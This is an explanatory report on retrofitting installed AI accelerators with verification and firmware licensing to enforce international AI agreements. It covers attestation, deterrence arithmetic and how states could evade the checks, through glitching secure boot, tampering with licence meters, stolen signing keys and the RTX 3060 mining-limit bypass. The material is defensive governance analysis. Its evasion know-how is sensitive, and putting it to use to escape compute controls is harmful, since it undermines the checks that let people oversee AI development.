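# Adding verification and licensing to AI chips already in use

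## What has to be added to existing chips, and against whom

AI accelerators are chips built for the arithmetic that AI uses, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's H100 is the best-known example. Training an advanced model takes thousands of accelerators working together for weeks. Few companies design these chips and even fewer can manufacture them, so governments that want to limit AI can enforce the limits through the chips. An international agreement might, for example, forbid training runs above a certain size or the use of models that have not passed agreed tests.

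Such an agreement would start with machines that are already running. In *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, the research institute Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI computing power in January 2026 at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s. It estimates that this stock tripled during 2025. The makers did not design these chips to prove to a foreign government what they compute, or to stop when a license expires. Some of the chips are in the territory of a party that the others distrust. Inspectors with full access could read everything on the machines, including trade secrets and perhaps military ones. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that transparency on that scale could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology between rivals.

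A retrofit is a change to accelerators, or to the equipment around them, after someone has bought and installed them. The owner is whoever holds and runs the accelerators, here a state or firms acting with it. The verifier is the party with the right under an agreement to check the owner's claims.

### One server, part by part

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, look for places in the hardware where a retrofit could go. One of their examples is Nvidia's NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators. Each tray holds four accelerators, two ordinary processors and four network cards.

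The accelerator is the best place to observe the work but the hardest to alter, because no one can add circuits to a finished chip. However, Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control cores, some with access to everything on the chip. These cores run firmware, the low-level code stored on a device to operate it. New firmware could give them new functions, such as halting the accelerator unless it receives periodic authorisation. An owner would find it difficult to tamper with signals that never leave the chip, but outsiders cannot easily confirm what firmware on a proprietary chip does.

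The chip's high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to it, holds the model's parameters and the intermediate results of the computation. This memory has little or no programmable logic, so a retrofit would have to read it from outside. Nvidia already lets other companies' devices read it, and a card in a spare slot of the tray could take samples. Petrie and Aarne doubt how far a verifier could trust these samples, because the data passes through several components on the way and a sophisticated owner might substitute false readings. Nvidia's security mode, confidential computing, also currently blocks this kind of access.

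The host processor is the ordinary processor that manages the accelerators and sends them work through a driver, which is software supplied by the accelerator's maker. Changes at this level are the quickest to make and the easiest to undo. Some host processors offer a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or change. The server can use this environment to produce an attestation, a statement that identifies the device and the software it started with and is signed with a key held in hardware.

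Each tray also has a management controller, a small computer that manages the server and measures things like power use. On the NVL72 it is a plug-in module, so an operator can replace it without replacing the main board. The data does not pass through it, though, so its readings are easier to fake.

The network card does sit on that path, connecting the server to the data centre's network. Operators can swap it for another make, as Amazon does in its own NVL72 systems. One proposal would put a guarantee processor there, a small processor that observes an accelerator's work and certifies compliance with agreed rules.

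Beyond the tray, nine switches join the 72 accelerators of a rack through very fast links, called the interconnect, and network cards connect each rack to the others over a slower network. For an H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3,000 gigabytes a second between chip and memory, 900 over the fast links, and 128 over the route to the wider network. A monitor at the network card can therefore capture at most about 4% of the traffic that a monitor at the memory could. But this includes the traffic that matters for large jobs, because a training run across many racks has to send its intermediate results over that network. A verifier could cap the capacity of these links, or fit the cables with network taps, which copy the traffic for checking without interrupting it. Seals, cameras and locked enclosures could go around all of this.

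### Showing what was done, and stopping what is not permitted

These additions serve two purposes, verification and licensing, which need different amounts of security. Verification produces evidence of what the accelerators did. It can work even if the owner remains free to misuse them, as long as the misuse would be detectable. Licensing makes the accelerators stop or slow down unless they hold a licence, which is a signed permission that expires. For example, Petrie and Aarne point out that attestation software on the host processor can make a record of work hard to falsify, but the owner can always start the machine with other software and produce no record. They also describe combining the two purposes by having the issuer renew a licence only after auditors have received evidence that the last period's work followed the rules.

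A licence in firmware depends on secure boot, which lets a device run only firmware signed with an approved key. The maker signs each release with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with the matching public key when it starts. The owner can read the firmware but cannot change any of it without invalidating the signature.

A signature check alone would not enforce a licence, because every older firmware release also has a valid signature. An owner could reinstall the last version without the licensing code. To prevent this, rollback protection stores a version number in the device's secure memory and rejects any firmware with a lower one.

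Whoever holds the signing key therefore decides what the accelerator will run. A treaty body cannot add a firmware licence to Nvidia's chips unless Nvidia signs it. The keyholder could also sign a later release that removes the licence or contains a hidden means of sabotage, so each side has to consider which government can put pressure on the keyholder. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's chips now supply more of China's AI computing power than Nvidia's do, if rated performance is the measure. Huawei, a Chinese company, holds the signing key for its own chips, so a firmware licence on them would bind the Chinese state only for as long as Huawei declined to help the state evade it. Several firms make the parts of a server, so the maker of the network card may cooperate with the verifier even if the maker of the accelerator does not.

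An attacker with physical access to a device can also defeat secure boot if the device isn't protected against electrical interference. The interference can make the signature check accept unsigned firmware, which the device then runs.

### Why not wait for new chips

Makers could build such mechanisms into future accelerators, and this would be more secure than most retrofits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in mechanisms would displace the others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after makers start active work. Putting the changes into all leading designs might take 1 to 4 years. The old generation would then remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new one went on sale. If makers began at the end of 2026, the changeover would be complete between autumn 2030 and late 2034.

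This is a rough estimate. The first range is close to a guess, because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. The second comes from sales data and describes how the old chips become a smaller share of total computing power while staying in use. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If this continues, every new chip carries the mechanism and no old chip retires, the old stock will make up 1/2.3^t of the total after t years, which is about a tenth after 2.7 years and 4% after 3.9. Growth has lately been a little faster. Epoch AI reports that the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which would shorten the wait by a few months. An agreement that slowed the building of data centres would lengthen it, and export controls would do the same for the countries they cut off from the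 newest chips. Petrie and Aarne say retrofits may matter most in those countries.

Retrofits also take time. Petrie and Aarne think a dedicated project could deploy one in 2 to 4 years if it turned out to fit easily into modern hardware. That range overlaps with the lower end of the wait for new chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, allow one to two years to develop a secure processor that sits beside the accelerator, and another year to manufacture and install it. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, wants deployment within weeks or months, and so restricts the design to components that already exist. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips, so monitors could count new chips at the source, but existing chips have to be found before they can be retrofitted.

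### Covert cheating

All this equipment would be in buildings the owner controls. Scher and Thiergart assume an attacker with the skills of the most advanced states, physical access to the chips and potentially billions of dollars to spend on defeating the checks. Cankaya assumes that the government and all its domestic companies work together, and adds that they can secretly rehearse an attack on copies of the equipment. Petrie and Aarne note that the Volkswagen emissions fraud involved dozens of employees, and they think a state could put hundreds of specialists on a secret effort.

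Such a state can break an agreement while trying not to be noticed (covert cheating) or without hiding it (open breach), for instance by expelling the inspectors and keeping the machines.

The theory of the covert case comes from cryptography. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) studies protocols for parties who will cheat if they can get away with it but do not want to be caught. Full protection against a party that will try anything is computationally demanding, so the paper uses a weaker standard. A protocol has a deterrence factor ε if it detects any attempt to cheat with a probability of at least ε. Some attempts succeed, but the risk of being caught deters cheating.

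Cankaya carries the idea over to AI agreements and words it as a condition. Cheating does not pay when

$$D \times C > G,$$

where D is the chance of detection, C the cost of being caught and G the expected gain. In this form the condition fits a state that keeps its gain even after detection, such as the finished model from a forbidden training run. The state then has G for certain and pays C with probability D.

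If the other parties can take the gain away, the state keeps it only if the cheating goes undetected, which has probability 1 − D. Cheating then has no expected net benefit when D × C is at least (1 − D) × G, or equivalently when D is at least G/(G + C). *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) gives the threshold in this second form. In its two examples, the penalty has to be at least nine times the gain if the chance of detection is 10%, and at least nineteen times if it is 5%.

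The two conditions differ greatly when detection is good. At D = 95%, a penalty worth about 5% of the gain is enough to deter a state that would forfeit what it gained. Deterring a state that would keep the gain takes a penalty slightly larger than the gain, about twenty times as much. Aumann and Lindell make the same point about bank robbers, who have less to fear from arrest if they may keep the money. A trained model is a file that is easy to copy and hide, so the harsher condition is probably the realistic one. Nobody can estimate C and G reliably, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the benefits of a violation may look very large to the state considering it.

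The chance of detection, at least, is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose that a fraction p of the owner's machines, or of the records of their work, would reveal a violation on inspection. One machine chosen at random misses the violation with probability 1 − p. If the verifier makes n independent choices, all of them miss with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of finding at least one bad machine is

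$$1 - (1 - p)^n.$$

With p = 1% and n = 300, this gives 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. The formula does not depend on the size of the fleet, so 300 inspections work as well for a million accelerators as for 30,000, if the same share is bad.

In a very large fleet, however, a cheater may need only a small share of the chips. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in 56 days. That is only 0.2% of a fleet of a million, and 300 inspections would have about a 46% chance of finding one of them. The verifier would need about 1,460 inspections to raise that chance to 95%. The formula also assumes that inspecting a bad chip always exposes it. If the owner can disguise half of the bad chips, the effective share in the first example falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the chance of detection falls from 95% to about 78%.

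The verifier must also control the random draw. *Verifiable Random Sampling* considers a cheater who can secretly repeat an audit that has a 10% chance of catching them and show only the best result. After five independent attempts, the chance of being caught falls to one in 100,000, and the penalty needed to deter cheating rises to 99,999 times the gain.

The sampling formula covers only declared machines and surviving records. Finding anything else, such as smuggled chips, requires outside evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025.

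A failed check has to lead to a consequence, but Cankaya stresses that it does not show whether the cause was cheating, a hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software. Accelerators fail often enough that an owner could plausibly blame the hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. A verifier would wreck the agreement if it treated every anomaly as a violation, but it would give the owner a way to cheat if it accepted every excuse. Cankaya proposes measuring the ordinary rate of false alarms beforehand and agreeing on a series of further disclosures that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

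### Open breach

A state that has stopped hiding no longer cares about detection. It has the machines and can work on them for as long as its rivals' reaction allows. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of technical experts looking for flaws. A flaw in firmware or in the licensing logic may let the state compromise every accelerator of the same type, since it can copy the attack across its fleet. If someone has to open and modify each machine, the effort grows with the number of machines and depends on how often the attack succeeds, how much equipment it needs and how long each machine takes. Escaping a licence may mean converting thousands or millions of devices, whereas stealing data may require defeating only one.

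The physical protection needed also depends on whether the state cheats covertly or breaches the agreement openly. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has interfered. That can be enough against covert cheating, because an inspector will eventually see the damage, but it doesn't stop the state from using the chips once inspectors have left. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects interference as it happens and erases keys or disables the chip, so it can still deny the state the use of its accelerators when no inspectors are present. How well it would do so is uncertain. Petrie and Aarne judge that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures that exist today, and they find it hard to estimate how much each additional device would cost to defeat. That cost largely determines whether an open breach gives the state a working fleet in a week or a few hundred accelerators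 a month.

A verifier choosing among retrofits therefore has four things to find out about each:

- Whose cooperation does it need? A new signature requires the maker, while a tap on a cable requires access to the building.
- What secret or seal does it rest on? It may be a signing key in a company's vault, a private key inside the chip or a strip of metal across a door.
- Does one successful break open a single machine, or all machines of that type?
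- What is left after an open breach, once the inspectors have gone and the owner still has the hardware?

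## Licences enforced by a firmware update

A firmware licence adds no hardware, so it could reach existing accelerators faster than most other retrofits. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a detailed design called offline licensing, so named because the accelerator never has to contact the issuer. The owner can fetch a licence on another computer and copy it to the machine as a small file.

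Petrie took the idea from two reports of January 2024, one by the RAND Corporation and one by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2024) presented security mechanisms on chips mainly as a way to enforce American export controls. Petrie's design has the same purpose. It would make a stolen or smuggled accelerator stop working once its licence ran out. The opponent in enforcing export controls is a smuggler or a front company, but under an agreement between states the same firmware would have to withstand a much stronger opponent.

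### From licence to halt

Each licence contains the identifier of one chip, a serial number and an allowance, which is the number of clock cycles (ticks of the chip's internal clock) the chip may run. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last just under seven days at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The issuer signs the licence with a secret key. The firmware contains the matching public key, and the maker signs the whole firmware, so the owner cannot substitute a different key.

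When the accelerator starts, secure boot checks the firmware, and the licensing code then looks for a licence in the chip's memory. It makes four checks:

- The identifier in the licence must match the chip's own. Otherwise an owner could run thousands of chips on one licence.
- The serial number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has already used.
- The allowance must be a sensible number (a negative one, for example, is invalid).
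- The signature must match the issuer's public key.

If any check fails, the chip reports that it has no licence and does no computing. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally. The meter runs down with every clock cycle, and when it reaches zero the chip halts and looks for the next licence. Owners could load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions.

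Switching the chip off wastes whatever remains of the current licence. Petrie accepts this loss because saving the remainder would require rewritable memory that the owner cannot write to, and existing chips may not have any to spare.

The strictest response to an expired licence is to halt the chip. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also consider slowing the chip down or restricting a single function, such as memory transfers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that RAND's version reduces the chip to 1% of its normal performance. This is less disruptive than a halt for an honest owner whose licence arrives late, but it is a weak limit on a large fleet, because a million accelerators at 1% have the combined speed of 10,000 at full performance.

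The meter could count something other than clock cycles. O'Gara and colleagues list arithmetic operations, memory traffic, energy and data sent to other chips, and note that many modern accelerators already track some of these. Petrie prefers cycles because every chip can count them and they closely track running time, which is easy to write rules about. Ansari is sceptical about relying on the H100's existing performance counters because Nvidia designed them for debugging and they are accessible through firmware interfaces.

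### What the hardware must already provide

The design depends on a signature check on firmware, protection against rollback to older firmware, and permanent memory that an attacker cannot easily alter. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 lists the first two. Petrie infers the third, because rollback protection has to store the lowest acceptable version number somewhere.

Nobody outside Nvidia knows how much of that memory is free. Petrie suggests recording used licences in eFuses, which are fuses on the chip that it can blow but never restore, and guesses that tens or hundreds of them may be unused. If each licence takes one fuse, 100 fuses are enough for eight years of monthly licences but less than two years of weekly ones. Each time the owner switches the chip off, that uses up another fuse. Short licences are the obvious way to control an owner who isn't trusted, but they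 may use up the free memory on existing chips.

Petrie describes a fallback that needs no record of past licences. At each start, the chip generates a random number and puts it into a request, which the owner sends to the issuer to sign. The chip accepts only a reply to that number, so the owner cannot reuse an old licence. The owner also cannot stockpile licences, because nobody can sign a request that the chip has not yet generated. The drawbacks are that the system is more complicated and every restart has to wait for the issuer.

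Petrie roughly estimates that a chip maker would need three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and, in the best case, a year to reach deployment on both new and existing chips. He adds that non-public details of the chips could change these figures. Two years later, Ansari still rates licensing as needing research, a grade for ideas without working prototypes, if it has to resist a state with physical access. He is more optimistic about licences that build on existing commercial security features.

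Commercial licensing of this kind already exists. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, which sells licences that unlock extra functions in Intel's processors. This is weak evidence that licences could enforce a treaty, because an Intel customer who defeats the licence saves only the price of a feature.

### How much computing a licence permits

Suppose an accelerator can do 10^15 operations a second and its owner keeps it 40% busy, counting only useful arithmetic. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, it performs

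$$10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \approx 1.04 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. Monthly licences for 10,000 such chips therefore permit about 10^25 operations. This happens to be the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, above which, as Ansari explains, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. An issuer who wanted to keep the owner of 10,000 chips below that level would have to grant less than a month's running time.

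The 40% utilisation figure is an assumption about the owner's software, however, and a licence counted in clock cycles does not enforce it. An owner who raises utilisation to 60% gets 1.56 × 10^25 operations from the same licences, and the maximum, at full utilisation, is 2.6 × 10^25. A cautious issuer would have to assume full utilisation and would then give honest owners less than they need.

The allowance is an even poorer guide to how the chips are used in a large fleet. Monthly licences for a million accelerators permit about 10^27 operations in total. An owner could divert 1% of the fleet to a forbidden run of 10^25 operations and finish it within the month, with a valid licence on every chip. Licences limit total computing but don't show how the owner divides it, so the verifier needs other evidence to catch the forbidden run. The issuer can then refuse the next licences.

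The issuer learns very little. To apply, an owner collects its chips' identifiers and sends them to the issuer. Email would be enough, so even a site with no outside connection can take part. The issuer then knows which chips the owner claims to have and how many licences it has requested for each. The issuer may also ask where the chips are and what they are used for, but it has only the owner's word for the answers. The code, data and model stay private, which is an advantage for sites with trade secrets or military work.

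With this small amount of information, the issuer gets a lot of control. If inspectors find that a chip is missing, the issuer can stop licensing it. Petrie also imagines regulators delaying licences for everyone if a new model turns out to have a very dangerous capability. Owners might hoard licences to prepare for such a delay, so he would require attested proof that the old ones have been used before more are issued. He would not let chip makers decide on licences, since they might hesitate to refuse their own customers, but their servers could distribute licences that a regulator has approved.

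### The mining limit on Nvidia's gaming cards

Nvidia tried a related restriction on cheaper chips in 2021. Cryptocurrency miners, who earn currency by computing, were competing with gamers for its graphics cards. Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060 would mine the currency Ethereum at reduced speed so that more cards would "end up in the hands of gamers" (quoted in bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver*, 2021).

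On 18 February 2021 Nvidia's Brian Del Rizzo wrote that the driver, the chip and the firmware performed a "secure handshake" to prevent removal of the mining limit, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. Nvidia also said that users could not restore the mining speed by returning to an older driver, according to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked via beta driver*.

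By the middle of March, less than a month after that statement, Nvidia had published a driver for software developers that still contained internal development code, which removed the limit in some configurations. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but HotHardware easily found copies elsewhere online. The signature checks did not block it because, as AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* points out, the driver was genuine and signed by Nvidia.

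Nvidia sold later cards with a revised limit on how fast they could mine Ethereum. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that let most of them mine at full speed. The limit lost its purpose that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

A similar mistake could happen with data-centre chips. Petrie warns that a chip will run any firmware that carries the maker's signature and a high enough version number, so a single faulty release would work indefinitely on every chip that had not moved to a later one. The maker can publish a correction that raises the minimum version, but the owner has to install it. A state that wanted to escape its licences would have no reason to do so, just as miners had no reason to replace a driver that was earning them money. Petrie recommends thorough tests before each release, outside auditors and rewards for researchers who privately report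 flaws. He wants people independent of the makers to do the testing because makers may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers.

Unlike the mining limit, which had to distinguish mining from games, a licence that counts clock cycles treats all work alike. An owner therefore gains nothing by disguising one kind of work as another, and Petrie expects the code to be simpler. He also puts the licence check in the firmware, so a driver released by mistake should not be able to remove it, provided that the driver has no part in the check.

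The gaming cards were easier to limit in one respect, because Nvidia built the limit in before it sold them. A retrofit has to get onto chips whose owners already have unrestricted use. However, an agreement between states could put inspectors into the data centres, whereas nobody inspected the miners' cards. Mining firms and hobbyists were able to remove the revised limit within about a year, and a state could spend far more on removing one.

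### Installation, tampering and expulsion

A state could decline the update and keep its old firmware. Petrie suggests that governments require the update by law where they can, and otherwise lists inducements such as easier approval of future chip purchases and continued warranty cover. These may work on companies, but a state that has signed an agreement would already have promised to install the firmware, and the problem is to confirm that it has.

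Inspectors could attend the installation. They would have to check that each chip's minimum version number had gone up, so that the old firmware could no longer start, and then collect an attestation of the new number. Petrie hopes that existing chips can include the number in their attestation reports, but he is not certain that they do. The procedure covers only the chips that the state presents, so a smuggled chip in an undeclared building would keep its old firmware and never need a licence.

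Once the firmware is in place, a covert cheater has to disable part of the mechanism in the chips it wants to misuse. One target is secure boot, which a firmware update cannot protect against electrical interference if the hardware does not. The cheater could also attack the meter, the record of used licences or the halting function. Petrie proposes using several meters and having the chip compare their readings. If the readings disagree, the chip would lose its remaining allowance. He also suggests tying the licence check to operations that the chip performs often and cannot easily do without.

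Petrie's main reassurance is that physical attacks may require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is a strong argument against a smuggler succeeding, but a state can buy the equipment and practise on spare chips. It may not need to alter many, since DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips. The state could keep requesting ordinary licences for the altered chips, so the issuer's records would look normal. Inspectors might find traces of tampering, but Petrie proposes tamper-evident packaging only for chips sold in future. A firmware licence alone gives little protection against a small covert programme by a capable state using existing chips.

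Licences have an advantage over purely observational methods when a state openly breaks the agreement. If the state expels the inspectors, the issuer stops sending licences, and the accelerators halt when their allowances run out. The table uses the assumptions above to show how much work the accelerators could still do if the state broke the agreement immediately after a renewal and had no licences in reserve.

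| Length of licence | Operations left, 10,000 chips | Operations left, 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^27 |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^25 |

Shorter licences help much more with the smaller fleet. With a million chips, even a one-day licence leaves enough computing to reach more than three times the EU threshold, although it would be hard to write software that could use all the chips efficiently on a single training run. Short licences can prevent months of unrestricted computing, but they cannot rule out one last large run. They would also make the owner depend on the issuer every day. A fault in the issuer's systems could shut down everything running on the chips, including hospitals' and banks' AI services, and few governments would accept that risk willingly.

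The state keeps the halted chips, and unless tamper-responsive enclosures protect them, its engineers can take as long as they need to make the chips run without a licence. No published test shows how long this would take on an H100. For new chips, Petrie (2025) proposes thousands of small circuits spread through the silicon, each of which disables its own part of the chip unless it has recently received authorisation.

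### Stolen keys and shared keys

The scheme depends on two secret keys, held by different parties. One is the issuer's key, which signs licences. Anyone who obtained it could write valid licences for every chip whose identifier they knew. The remedy is a new firmware release with a new public key, but a state that benefits from the theft would not install it.

To protect against stolen keys, Petrie suggests that each licence should need signatures from several regulators, or from a set fraction of them, such as two-thirds. If there are n regulators and a licence needs k signatures, a thief has to steal k keys to forge one, and n − k + 1 regulators can block all licences by refusing to sign. With nine regulators and a two-thirds rule, a thief needs six keys, and four regulators can block licences. Requiring all nine signatures gives the best protection against forgery, but lets any single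 regulator switch off everyone's accelerators.

The maker's firmware key is more dangerous to lose, because a thief could use it to remove the licence check from every chip of that type. Requiring additional signatures on the licences does not help, because that requirement is part of the firmware. An employee of the maker could do the same damage by slipping a back door into an official release. Nvidia has already lost less important keys. In early 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into the company and leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows drivers, and criminals used them to sign malware.

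The parties could also share the firmware key. Known cryptographic methods divide a signing key among several holders, who must cooperate to produce one ordinary signature that existing chips could check without any change. But the maker has had the complete key since it made the chips, and it cannot prove that it has kept no copy. A rival government may reject the arrangement for that reason. Ansari rates shared cryptographic control over training runs as speculative, including schemes in which several governments approve operating licences. He knows of no prototype, and nobody has settled what should happen when one signatory does not respond.

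A government with power over a chipmaker, as China has over Huawei, could have it sign firmware that doesn't require licences, and so would not need to steal the signing key. Attestation would not reliably expose such firmware from Huawei, because Huawei also controls the keys and firmware that its chips' attestations depend on. The United States could likewise have Nvidia remove the licence requirement from accelerators in American data centres. It could also have Nvidia sign a release that permanently disables Nvidia accelerators in China, if it could get that release installed there.

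In an agreement between the United States and China, firmware licences would therefore not bind either country's use of its own makers' chips. They could restrict a state's chips against its wishes only if those were Nvidia chips in China or Huawei chips in the United States. This lopsided result suits export control, where one government wants power over goods it has allowed to leave the country, but it is a poor basis for a treaty between equals. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political, since many states will refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them. Nvidia also objects, calling any secret back door a dangerous vulnerability, as the Taipei Times (2025) reported.

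Shared signing authority can reduce the danger that one government abuses its position, but it cannot make Washington trust Huawei's key or Beijing trust Nvidia's. To check chips that a state makes itself, a verifier would have to rely on equipment that the state's firms did not make and do not control.

### Foster's plan for a US licensing law

The first legal requirement for operating licences may come from the United States. In May 2025, Bill Foster, a Democratic US representative from Illinois and former particle physicist who has designed chips, was planning a bill aimed at tracking exported AI chips and preventing them from starting up if they were not properly licensed under export controls, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Reuters described licensing as technically harder than tracking.

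Since then Congress has focused on tracking chips. Foster co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, which would help the government find diverted chips but, as the Argentine news site Infobae notes, would not disable them. In November 2026 he announced a stricter bill for 2027. It would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting.

At the end of November this was still only an announcement. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* described chip bills before Congress that cover location tracking, congressional oversight of exports, chipmaking equipment and remote access to computing power. None would make accelerators depend on a licence. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill already included several of these proposals, among them the Chip Security Act, according to The Straits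 Times' *Tougher curbs on AI chip sales to China likely*.

A law like the one Foster proposes could require Nvidia to write and sign the necessary firmware. No treaty body has the power to require this. The proposal has no text, so it is unclear whether the law would cover chips that customers already have. If it did, American owners would have to install the update, but someone would still have to persuade Chinese owners to install it on accelerators in Chinese data centres.

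## Attestation through the host processor

Attestation gives the verifier signed evidence of the software an accelerator started with but, unlike a licence, does not control whether the accelerator runs. Nvidia already sells attestation as part of its security mode, confidential computing. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) presents the mode as a way to keep data and code secret from the people who operate the machines. For example, a hospital could use it to rent accelerators from a cloud company without letting the company's staff read patients' records.

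Nvidia's mode depends on the host processor. Cloud companies usually rent out virtual machines, which are programs that behave like separate computers. The host software that runs a virtual machine can normally read all of that machine's memory. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are processor features that encrypt this memory and block the host software from accessing it, which makes the virtual machine a trusted execution environment. Nvidia's mode extends the protected area to the accelerator.

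A state that runs its own machines may want to hide its data from the verifier or lie about what it ran, but it has no need to hide the data from itself.

### From the factory key to the signed report

One attestation goes roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a private signing key into each accelerator. According to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host. AMD and Intel processors also have signing keys that the verifier can trace back to the maker.
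2. When the accelerator starts, secure boot checks its firmware, and the hardware then blocks changes to it until the next reset. The host processor measures the virtual machine, which means computing a hash of the software in it. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original.
3. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the accelerator agree on a secret session key. They use it to encrypt whatever passes between them.
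4. The verifier sends a random number as a challenge. The processor and the accelerator each put it into a report of their measurements and sign the report. An old report would contain the wrong number, so the owner cannot reuse one.
5. The verifier checks both signatures and compares the measurements with a list of known good values. In commercial use, the customer waits for this result before sending the key that decrypts its model or data.

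The session key comes from a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In the simplest version, both sides know a large prime number p and another number g. The driver chooses a secret a and sends g^a, the firmware chooses a secret b and sends g^b, and each side raises what it has received to the power of its own secret. Both arrive at the same number:

$$(g^a)^b = (g^b)^a = g^{ab} \pmod p$$

Someone who records both messages cannot feasibly work out g^{ab}. Each later message carries a tag that exposes any alteration, and both sides count the messages, so a repeated one fails the check.

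The verifier needs reports from both the accelerator and the host processor. The accelerator's report identifies the chip and its firmware, but only the processor's report covers the driver and the training program, which run on the host. If the processor's report is false, the combined attestation is unreliable even if the accelerator's key is safe.

Nvidia, AMD and Intel are all American companies, so a Chinese verifier checking American data centres would have as much reason to distrust AMD's and Intel's attestation keys as Nvidia's firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features inside AI chips. Doubts about whether both sides can trust the same chips also arise with network taps.

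### Supported machines in 2026

Nvidia introduced confidential computing with its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, so older accelerators cannot use it. The table shows how many accelerators can share one protected environment.

| Generation | Accelerators in one environment | Fast links between them |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | 1, or all 8 in a server | Not encrypted |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | 1, or up to 8 in a server | Encrypted |
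| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72 in a rack | Encrypted |

The mode already supported several accelerators at once by April 2026, when Ansari wrote that it did not. Nvidia's white paper of August 2025 covered the eight-accelerator servers, and Nvidia had announced general availability for the Hopper version. According to VentureBeat, the Rubin rack, which Nvidia presented at the CES trade show in 2026, is the first to protect processors, accelerators and fast links across a whole rack. Nvidia describes it as a single security domain of 72 accelerators and 36 host processors, but it does not help secure machines already in use.

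Those machines also need a suitable host processor. For one common way of installing confidential mode, Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists two generations of AMD processors and two of Intel's. All the accelerators in a server must be in the mode and belong to the same virtual machine. The document's list of accelerators includes eight-accelerator Blackwell servers but not the Blackwell version of the NVL72 rack. Owners of supported servers can switch the mode on without new hardware, but an owner with an older host processor would have to replace that processor.

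Nvidia added another option, Confidential Bare Metal, on 21 October 2026. It lets AI developers run sensitive work on dedicated servers at another company's site, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The developer operates and verifies the environment, and the hosting company stays outside it. This helps a developer that distrusts its host, but a state may own both the model and the site.

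The largest environment these documents describe is one rack. Training on 2,048 chips, as DeepSeek did for V3, would need 256 eight-accelerator servers, each with its own attestation, or 29 of the new racks. Software would have to combine the separate reports into one record, for example by making the servers authenticate one another and log the result. O'Gara and colleagues list attestation across many servers as an open research question.

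The mode slows an honest owner's chips only slightly, at least when they run finished models. In Nvidia's tests on B300 accelerators with a large Qwen model, it reduced output by 1% to 7.5%. The tests did not include training.

### Signed records of a training run

An attestation identifies the software at the start of a session, but a training run lasts for weeks and loads a lot of code and data after that. Petrie and Aarne describe work by two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, to produce a credible record of how a developer trained a model. In EQTY's approach, the processor and the accelerator use their hardware keys to sign a record of the software first loaded and a new key for that session. The session key then signs all the code and data that the machine loads for training. An auditor who receives the detailed logs can check the signatures and confirm that the software ran as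 claimed.

Suppose a developer trains a model in ten sessions. At the end of each session the machine saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model, and the next session loads it. The log contains a hash of each checkpoint. If the sixth session loads a checkpoint that no recorded session saved, someone has trained or altered the model without logging it. The auditor can find such breaks in the history of a declared model, but the log contains no trace of a separate model that the developer never declared.

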